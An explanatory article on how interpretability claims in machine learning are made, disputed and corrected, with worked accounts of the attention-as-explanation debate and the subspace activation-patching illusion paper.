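# How interpretability papers are criticised, answered and corrected at machine learning venues

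## Interpretability claims and the ways to dispute them in print

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets from examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows to answer a question, so researchers have to work them out by experiment. They publish the results mostly as conference papers, and other researchers have disputed many of them in their own papers, blog posts, public comments or social media threads.

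A dispute over an interpretability claim raises the scientific question of whether the evidence supports the claim. It also raises the practical questions of where critics can publish an objection once the paper is out, and whether the paper's readers will see it.

### What an interpretability claim is

A language model is a network that continues a text. Given the words "The Colosseum is in", it outputs "Rome", which anyone can check by typing them in. An interpretability claim is about how the network produces that output, for example that it stores the locations of landmarks in its early layers and retrieves this one. The claim may be false even though the output is right, because a network that outputs "Rome" for any famous building with an Italian-sounding name would give the same output. Testing the model on the Leaning Tower of Pisa would distinguish the two explanations.

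*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the work as three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A description is only a candidate until someone has tested it thoroughly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It lists four ways testing can go wrong. The result may vary with the data or with random choices in the analysis. Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit the network poorly. Several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well. Or the researchers may have measured one quantity and made a claim about another. Ordinary statistical care deals with the variation but does little about a mismatch between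 measurement and claim, which can occur even when every number in the paper is right.

### Activations, patches, probes and autoencoders

A network processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. Researchers who studied activations one number at a time found that a single position in the list (a neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things.

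A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and many researchers now look for meaningful directions in that space. Under the "linear representation hypothesis", each concept has its own direction, and an activation *x* is roughly a sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction and each *a* is the strength of that concept in the text. A subspace is a flat space that contains several directions. Sharkey and colleagues find support for the view that networks represent some concepts linearly. Some models are counterexamples to the stronger view that networks represent all concepts linearly.

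Activation patching tests whether a given activation matters to the output. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activation at one layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carried information about which landmark the sentence named. The researcher then repeats the test for the other layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a typical finding. Its experiments patch between "the linguist will see the student" and the same sentence about an actor, and the network has to fill in who did the seeing. Patching shifts the answer at the word for the person in early layers and at the end of the text in late layers.

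The choice of prompts limits what a patch can show. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" help locate where the network keeps track of language, but reveal nothing about landmarks. The direction of the swap matters too. A component C might respond only when components A and B both carry the right information. Copying the right value of A into a run on the wrong prompt would then change nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying the wrong value of A into a run on the right prompt would break the answer. One careful team could therefore report that A is irrelevant and another that it is essential, even though they studied the same network. Researchers can also patch only one subspace of an activation, which led to a dispute over whether the results can be illusions.

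A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes one task in which the property is whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researcher records the network's activation for each name in a labelled list, then fits a weighted sum of the activation's values that is high for players and low for everyone else. If the sum also works on new names, the information is present in the activations, but the probe cannot show whether the network uses it.

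A sparse autoencoder needs no property chosen in advance. It is a small extra network that takes in an activation *x*, converts it into a longer list *z* whose entries are nearly all zero, and rebuilds from *z* an approximation *x̂*. In one common version, training minimises

‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the error of the copy and the second grows as more entries of *z* come into play. The number λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in a learned dictionary. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in this way, and by manipulating it produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers. The term for changing a model's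 behaviour through its activations is steering.

An autoencoder never copies a model's activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the real activations with copies from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### How a machine learning paper reaches print

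Authors often begin with a preprint, a version posted publicly online without peer review. Some then present the work at a workshop, a small meeting held alongside a conference. Many workshops are "non-archival", meaning that a paper presented there does not count as published, so its authors may still submit it to a conference.

Conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. The deadline for full papers at NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest conferences in the field, was 6 May. Authors received their reviews on 22 July and could discuss them with reviewers from 27 July to 3 August. Decisions followed on 24 September, ahead of the conference in December. ICLR, another large conference, gave reviewers three weeks in October 2025 to read the papers for its 2026 edition.

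During the discussion period, NeurIPS lets authors answer their reviewers but not upload a new version of the paper. After acceptance, they prepare a final "camera-ready" version, to which they can make minor changes for a short time after the conference. The paper then stays in the proceedings, the conference's permanent record. NeurIPS and ICLR both run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion. NeurIPS makes the reviews of accepted papers public there. ICLR keeps all submissions public with their authors' names, including rejected ones.

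Acceptance at a machine learning conference is limited evidence that an interpretability paper is correct. The organisers of ICLR ask reviewers to judge both correctness and significance, but concede that correctness "can require a huge amount of work to verify". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, say from their own experience that finding and properly demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer than the several weeks a reviewer has. They also say that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as less than a decade earlier. An accepted paper has been read by a few busy reviewers over a few weeks, and the people who read it most closely may do so only after it is accepted.

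Journals have editors who can act after a paper is published. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) accepts submissions all year round and puts technical correctness ahead of significance. At the end of 2024 it had 418 action editors, who handle individual papers, and 2,026 reviewers, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). Its editors-in-chief may retract a published paper whose findings are erroneous, whether through misconduct or honest error, under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. The retracted paper stays online, marked with its status. A conference's programme chairs serve for only one edition, and the largest conferences generally have no official procedure for correcting a paper afterwards. Some journal papers are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS is presenting 88 at its 2026 meeting, 64 of them from TMLR.

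### Six kinds of response

A critique is a paper or post arguing that a published claim is wrong, overstated or badly supported. A reply answers a critique, and may be written by the criticised authors or by anyone else who wants to defend the claim or the method. A comment is a short response that appears with the paper it discusses, on the same web page or in the same journal, and it may also be a critique. A replication is a new attempt to obtain a published result, using the same code, data and models or different ones.

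All of these leave the paper unchanged. A correction is a change or notice, from the authors or the venue, that amends a published paper. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Journals tend to choose between the two by how serious the error is. Under Lund University's *Post-publication updates*, rules for a journal the university hosts, a footnote in the updated article can record a change. An error that invalidates the conclusions leads to a retraction, with a notice published as a separate article that links to the original.

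Real cases do not always fit a single category. Suppose a team trains a probe that detects happy and unhappy sentiment in a network's activations, and concludes that the network uses sentiment to choose its answers. A second team runs the same code and gets exactly the same accuracy, but objects that the probe shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the network uses it. The rerun is a successful replication, and the objection is a critique that would be just as strong without it. Schaeffer and colleagues give a published parallel from outside interpretability. Several papers predicted that generative models would degrade rapidly as each generation trained on the output of the one before. That does happen if each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, but other researchers who trained on a mixture of real and generated data saw little or no degradation.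 The original experiments need no correction, because the error was in basing a general forecast on a special case.

A failed replication is harder to interpret when it used a different model. If one team finds a mechanism for looking up landmarks in one network and a second team cannot find it in another, both may be right about the network they studied. The failure counts against the first paper only to the extent that it made a claim about networks in general, and a critic who says it did has to argue for that reading. Much smaller changes can also alter the outcome. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that different choices of metric and method in patching could lead to different interpretations. One well-known set-up adds random noise to the prompt to make the model answer wrongly, but with slightly less noise than in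 the original, the model still gets the right answer. The choice of training data can matter too. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

Preprints can change without announcement. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and obtained latents that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. In an early version, they concluded that sparse autoencoders may give only limited insight into what a network has learned. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, they make the narrower claim that high average scores are not enough by themselves. Authors ought to refine their claims before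 publication, and such a revision is not a correction because there is no published paper to amend. But it can leave a critic disputing a sentence that is no longer in the paper. Authors who find an error after the conference may also fix only the preprint, which leaves the error in the proceedings and its readers without a correction.

### Six tests of a workable mechanism

Comment pages, replication programmes and retraction rules are all mechanisms for dealing with disputed claims. They can be compared on six criteria, which conflict to some extent because a mechanism open to everybody is hard to supervise. The examples come from Schaeffer and colleagues, who relied partly on anecdote because there is little systematic evidence on criticism after publication.

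1. Outsiders can use it. Ordinary conference review mostly fails here, because it belongs to the assigned reviewers and ends with the decision. Social media does better, though it leaves out researchers who are not active on the platform where the argument takes place.

2. Independent experts check the criticism. Critics make mistakes too. One team reported that a published defence against adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a network) was not robust, then discovered errors in its own experiments and had to revise the charge.

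3. Readers of the original paper see it. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader can only learn this by piecing together comments from around the internet.

4. The criticised authors can answer. They know their own code best and may be able to point to a setting that the critic got wrong. Without a place for the answer, an unfounded accusation can damage the reputation of people whose work was sound.

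5. The work earns credit. A researcher noticed that the authors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He judged that the field would not value a paper on the point, and the finding never got beyond Twitter.

6. It can change the status of the claim. A 2020 paper from OpenAI gave an exact formula for how far a model's outputs shift when one keeps only the best of several attempts. Later authors proved that the formula gives only a loose upper limit. By then other studies had relied on it, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has gone back to see whether their results change.

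## What counts as an explanation: the dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are numbers that set how much a network draws on each word of a text, and many researchers had taken them to show which words were responsible for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) criticised this interpretation at NAACL in June 2019, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied at EMNLP that November. Both are major conferences on natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote that Wallace had himself interpreted attention weights this way.

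### Attention weights in a text classifier

Most of the networks in this dispute were classifiers built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its activation after each word. Jain and Wallace mainly used a version that reads in both directions. It produces one activation *h* for each word, and *h* also carries information about the surrounding words.

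The classifier has to turn all these activations into a single answer, such as whether a film review is positive. An attention layer gives each activation a score and converts the scores into weights *α* that add up to 1. Unlike the weights fixed in training, the network computes these afresh for every text. It then forms the sum

*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + *α*₃*h*₃ + …

and a final layer turns the sum into a probability. For "a brilliant film", the attention weights might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A heatmap that shades each word by its weight would highlight "brilliant", and a reader would naturally conclude that this word made the review positive.

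But the activation at "film" may also encode that the film is brilliant. If so, moving most of the weight from "brilliant" to "film" would change the heatmap but not the answer.

### The critique and its two premises

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven tasks with two possible labels each. Two tasks used film reviews, one used tweets about drug side effects, one used newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, and one used world or business news. The other two used hospital discharge notes, sorted by diabetes diagnosis in one task and by type of anaemia in the other. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

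Their first premise was that attention weights, if they explain an answer, should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

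In the NAACL version of "Attention is not Explanation", the average Kendall τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 for long film reviews, which means the two measures ordered roughly 72% of word pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%. For hockey and baseball posts, τ was 0.07 in one class and 0.21 in the other, and in one question-answering task it was −0.02. No task averaged above 0.5. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention, by 0.2 or more on average.

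When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. The weaker agreement with the LSTM therefore seems to come largely from the way a recurrent network mixes information between words. Jain and Wallace did not treat the measures they compared with attention as ground truth, and they acknowledged that how strong the agreement should be is subjective.

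The second premise, exclusivity, was that if the weights explain the answer, very different weights should produce a different answer. Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and recorded the median change in output. For many texts, this change was small even when one word had held most of the weight.

They then searched each text for adversarial weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals but produced almost the same output. In the classification tasks, the predicted probability could change by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. The network gave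 one review, which included the words "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights highlighted "waste", but when adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead, the probability was still 0.01.

Notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights there did change the model's answer, probably because a few words, such as "diabetic", are enough to determine it.

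### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter began by retraining the LSTM classifiers on six of the seven two-way tasks, and got scores close to the published ones. They left out the tweet task because some of the tweets were no longer online. They also found the consistency experiments convincing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the requirement that an explanation be exclusive. They objected that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights of a finished network, separately for each text. The part of the network that computes those weights had been trained together with the rest, and nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the adversarial weights. They also argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false. They wrote that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A long review has about 179 words to combine into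 a single number, so many combinations can be expected to give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained the same classifier with every word weighted equally and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on world and business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey and baseball. If a network does as well without learned weights, shuffling them will change little, so the last two tasks cannot support the exclusivity argument, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them. They kept the short film reviews, where F1 fell by less than 0.01, as a borderline case.

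Jain and Wallace had given no baseline for how much attention weights differ between ordinary networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The weights varied widely between classifiers on notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the adversarial differences there less remarkable. On short film reviews they barely varied, and the adversarial weights lie well outside that normal range, which supports Jain and Wallace's critique.

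Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the attention weights are arbitrary. They took the weights from the LSTM and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The LSTM's weights did better than equal weights on all four remaining tasks, and better than weights the simpler network learned itself, though on short reviews the gains were only about a point.

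**A consistent adversary.** Last, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*ᵦ) − *λ* KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*ᵦ)

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original. In a two-way task, TVD is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. KL measures how far the adversary's attention weights are from the original's, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. Because a single network had to produce the weights for every text, this removed most of the freedom that Jain and Wallace's search had enjoyed.

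Such adversaries do exist. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found one with a JSD above 0.4 and an F1 about as good as the original's. They conceded that this lends support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy. They then put the adversaries' weights into the simple network, with these F1 scores:

| Task | Equal weights | Learned by the simple network | From the original LSTM | From the adversary |
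|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia notes, the adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the attention layer learns real information in training about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily reproduce it.

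The test is less decisive on the question Jain and Wallace had asked. A network that sees words one at a time scores higher when the weights fall on informative words, so the low scores show that the adversary's weights fall elsewhere, but not that the original LSTM reached its answers through the words it highlighted. The results on the long film reviews even suggest otherwise. The adversary in the table had a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, yet its own F1 on the reviews was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. An LSTM of this design can evidently classify reviews just as well while attending to words that predict the label poorly on their own.

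### What the critics conceded

Jain and Wallace had softened parts of their argument before the reply appeared at EMNLP. In an early preprint, they wrote of the film review that "both *waste* and *was* cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the output. The NAACL version omits that sentence and adds that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that an answer may have several plausible explanations. They maintained that a model should highlight all of them in that case, but allowed that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. The abstract still concluded that standard attention "should not be treated as though" it explained anything.

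Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their theoretical objections in a blog post on Medium, and Jain and Wallace joined the online discussion that followed. After NAACL, Jain and Wallace uploaded a new version of their preprint that addressed some of the points raised. Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper responds to this version, but the NAACL proceedings contain the earlier one.

By the end of 2019 the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Attention in these LSTM classifiers matched other importance measures poorly, and in some tasks a model could make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true account of how a model links input to output. They still held that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the task. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language*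 (2020), they warned against a "one-size-fits-all stance".

In July 2020 all four researchers published a joint paper at the ACL conference, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. It uses a kind of model that Jain and Wallace had already recommended in their critique, one that first selects a few words and then predicts from those alone. The selected words are therefore responsible for the output by design.

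### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the remaining disagreement was over the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued that attention might offer a plausible explanation even where it was not a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction the basis for judging such claims.

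An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A judge who relied on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend could do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people can only say whether an explanation looks right.

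They also identified the assumptions behind the two 2019 papers. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so two different heatmaps for one decision cannot both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This second assumption is open to doubt, because two networks could classify every review identically while reasoning differently, and a faithful method should then give different explanations for them. The consistent adversary may be such a network, in which case its existence does not count against the original model's attention weights.

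Jacovi and Goldberg thought that this way of arguing would always end in a negative result. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can find an input on which it fails. Others had already done this for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to a network. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness instead, by asking for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

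### Where later work left the question

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), by Vashishth and colleagues, later reported that attention weights are interpretable only in tasks where the model's predictions depend on them. In tasks with a single input text, such as judging the sentiment of a review, attention acted more like a gate that scales each activation up or down. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply had used six tasks, all with a single input text, so they had defended attention where the case for it was weakest.

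*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the papers on the dispute. Several supported Jain and Wallace. In one, deleting the words ranked highest by attention changed the model's decision less often than deleting those ranked highest by gradients. Another found that LSTM classifiers put much of their attention on punctuation, which makes the heatmaps implausible as well as unfaithful. The evidence was more favourable to attention in tasks about grammar. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, particular attention components track relations such as the one between a verb and its object. But these findings describe what a component does in general, and the 2019 dispute was about why a model gave one particular answer.

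Later work has cast more doubt on the consistency premise, which both sides had accepted, that a good explanation should agree with other measures of importance. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared attention with five newer measures and again found no strong correlation. But in a transformer, none of those measures correlated strongly with each other either, so poor agreement with one of them is little evidence against attention in particular. The paper calls on researchers to stop using rank correlation as a test of explanations.

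Bibal and colleagues describe a proof that also gives reason for caution with transformers. It shows that a transformer's attention weights can be split into two parts, only one of which affects the output. A heatmap of the raw weights shows both together. Researchers now often treat attention as a clue to be checked by other means. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes produce a word they have been told to avoid, tested whether the failures came from attending to the forbidden word in the instruction. The word received almost the same share of attention when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012). The paper adds that attention weights are a "routing signal" and do not directly show what information the model uses.

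## What counts as an illusion: the subspace patching paper

Activation patching is a more demanding test than an attention heatmap because it intervenes in a network's computation instead of only displaying numbers from it. But Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching only a subspace of an activation can mislead researchers about which parts the network uses. The patch may change the output exactly as predicted, but through a route that the network does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

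### Patching along a single direction

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network keeps the city of a landmark along one direction *v* in the activations of some layer, where *v* has length 1. Input A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and input B is "The Colosseum is in". The value of an activation along *v* is the dot product *p* = *v* · act, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Patching from A into B along *v* then gives

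act_B (patched) = act_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B) *v*

The new activation has A's value along *v* and B's values in every direction at right angles to *v*. If *v* holds the city, the answer should change from "Rome" to "Paris".

An activation space contains infinitely many directions, so nobody can try them all. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by training. It patches along a candidate direction, compares the output with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the direction to bring the two closer. The training depends only on the outputs, not on how the network produces them.

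A patch along *v* can work only if the two inputs have different values along *v* and if changing that value affects the output. A direction that the network uses to pass on the city has both properties. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that *v* can also get them from two unrelated directions:

- A direction is **causally disconnected** if setting the value along it to anything at all leaves the output the same. The value may still differ from one input to another.
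- A direction is **dormant** if swapping its values between ordinary inputs makes almost no difference to the output, but some other value would change the output substantially. Typically, all ordinary inputs have about the same value along it.

Patching along either direction alone has little or no effect. Let *v* be the sum of the two, scaled to length 1. The inputs differ along *v* because they differ along the disconnected direction. Patching along *v* therefore adds a multiple of *v* to the activation, which also moves the activation along the dormant direction, to a value that no ordinary input produces. This changes the output. If *v* lies at an angle *α* to the disconnected direction, the movement along the dormant one is proportional to cos *α* sin *α*, so the effect is strongest at 45 degrees, when *v* contains equal parts of both directions.

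### A network with three hidden numbers

A very small network can produce the effect. It takes in a number *x*, computes the hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*, so the network returns its input. Only the third hidden number contributes to the output. The first is disconnected, since its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, but a nonzero value there would add twice that value to the output.

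The hidden activation is (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. Patching the third number from the second run into the first run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Now patch along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead. The value along *v* is 1/√2 for the input 1 and 5/√2 for the input 5, a difference of 4/√2. Multiplying this difference by *v* gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is

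0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

which is also what a change of input would produce, even though the third number is still 1. A test that looks only at the output cannot tell the two patches apart. A larger patch can. If the researcher replaces the first and second numbers completely, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The patch along *v* changes the output, but a patch of the whole plane that contains *v* does nothing.

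Makelov and colleagues show that the toy network can also be written in rotated coordinates, in which *v* carries the input to the output and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so the toy network alone cannot establish which direction is the real one. Calling a patch illusory in a real network therefore requires some reason to treat certain parts of that network as its natural units.

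### The indirect object experiment

The main experiment used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out much of how it does so. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Four of them, in layers 7 and 8, signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Three more, in layers 9 and 10, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

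The signal travels from one group of heads to the other through the residual stream, which holds 768 numbers at each position. Every layer adds its output to these numbers, and later layers take their input from them. The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, lies between the two groups. It expands the 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix *W*_out to get 768 numbers again. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task, which made it a good place to look for an illusion.

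Since *W*_out maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, at least 2,304 of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. These make up its nullspace, so every direction there is causally disconnected. The directions that do affect the output make up its row space. Any direction in the MLP's activations is the sum of a nullspace part and a row-space part, and a researcher can patch along each separately. In an illusion the row-space part is dormant, so patching along it alone should have little effect.

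Makelov and colleagues patched between pairs of texts that differed only in the order of the names in the first sentence, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". A successful patch would make the model answer "John", the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last word. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence pattern that had not appeared in training.

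They measured success by logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words. The logit difference is the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Without a patch it averaged about 3.3, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely. The main metric is the fractional logit difference decrease:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference with the patch) / (logit difference without it)

An FLDD of 0% means the patch changed nothing. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely. A negative value means the patch made the model more confident in the correct name. The second metric, interchange accuracy, is the share of texts in which the patch makes the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

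| What was patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's nullspace part, although that part cannot influence the output on its own. Patching the whole MLP, which contains the direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. The MLP's contribution to the residual stream normally depended only weakly on the order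 of the names, but it depended strongly on that order after the patch.

With an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, the patch hardly ever changed the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues regard FLDD as the better metric here because four heads write the signal and three read it, so changing one component would rarely be enough to reverse the answer. A component that accounts for half of the logit difference would still look important to anyone mapping the mechanism. This is a fair defence, but it narrows the result, because a researcher who went by interchange accuracy alone would have discarded this direction. Searching for a subspace of 100 dimensions instead of one raised the FLDD only to 62% and the accuracy to 13%. These fell to 17% and 2% when the patch treated the nullspace and row-space parts separately.

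The researchers also tested an MLP with random weights. Replacing the real MLP with it could ruin the model's text, so they left the real one in place. They trained a direction in the random MLP and added to the real output only the change that the patch caused in the random output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP had. A random MLP has no learned representation of the names' order, so a successful DAS search in an MLP is poor evidence that the MLP contains one.

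### A direction that passes the same tests

The direction in the residual stream behaved differently. Patching its row-space part had nearly the full effect, and so did patching the whole stream. The comparison with the MLP is not exact, because the later layers together read from every part of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore had to define the nullspace as the part that the three name-copying heads do not read. Other components can still read it, which may be why patching the nullspace part had some effect.

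They had other evidence for this direction. They separately calculated which direction in the stream would most strongly shift the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, where identical directions score 1 and two random ones would score about 0.03. The four heads known to produce the signal also wrote to the DAS direction, while the layer 8 MLP did not.

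Where the patch is applied also matters. Everything that earlier layers have computed at the last word must pass through the residual stream, so no signal there can bypass the patch, whereas information can go around an MLP. The same search method found a misleading direction in the MLP and a faithful one in the residual stream, which limits how far the paper counts against DAS itself.

### False facts and rank-one edits

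The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, from eight types of relation, such as a landmark's location. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would replace one answer with the other, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They repeated this across the model's layers.

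These patches often changed the answer itself, which the MLP patch in the names task had rarely done. The effect vanished when the researchers patched only the row-space part, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. The difference between the activations for the two subjects was much more closely aligned with the nullspace part (cosine similarity about 0.9) than with the row-space part (about 0.4). But the search was also easier here, because each direction had to work for only one pair of facts, whereas the directions in the names task had to work for unfamiliar names and sentences.

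The result bears on model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to make it state a different fact. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022), replaces the matrix *W*_out of one MLP with *W*_out + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are vectors. For any activation *u*, the edit adds (*b* · *u*)*a* to the layer's output. The edit is rank-one, meaning everything it adds lies along the single direction *a*.

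A patch along *v* does something very similar. If *u*_A and *u*_B are the MLP's activations for the two facts, patching from B into A changes the layer's output by

((*u*_B − *u*_A) · *v*) *W*_out *v*

Setting *a* equal to this expression and choosing any *b* for which *b* · *u*_A = 1 gives an edit with exactly the same effect as the patch at that word. Many choices of *b* meet this condition, and the proof also gives the one that disturbs the rest of the model least. The edit is permanent and applies at every word, while the patch applies at only one. The two could therefore have led to different answers, but they hardly did in the experiments.

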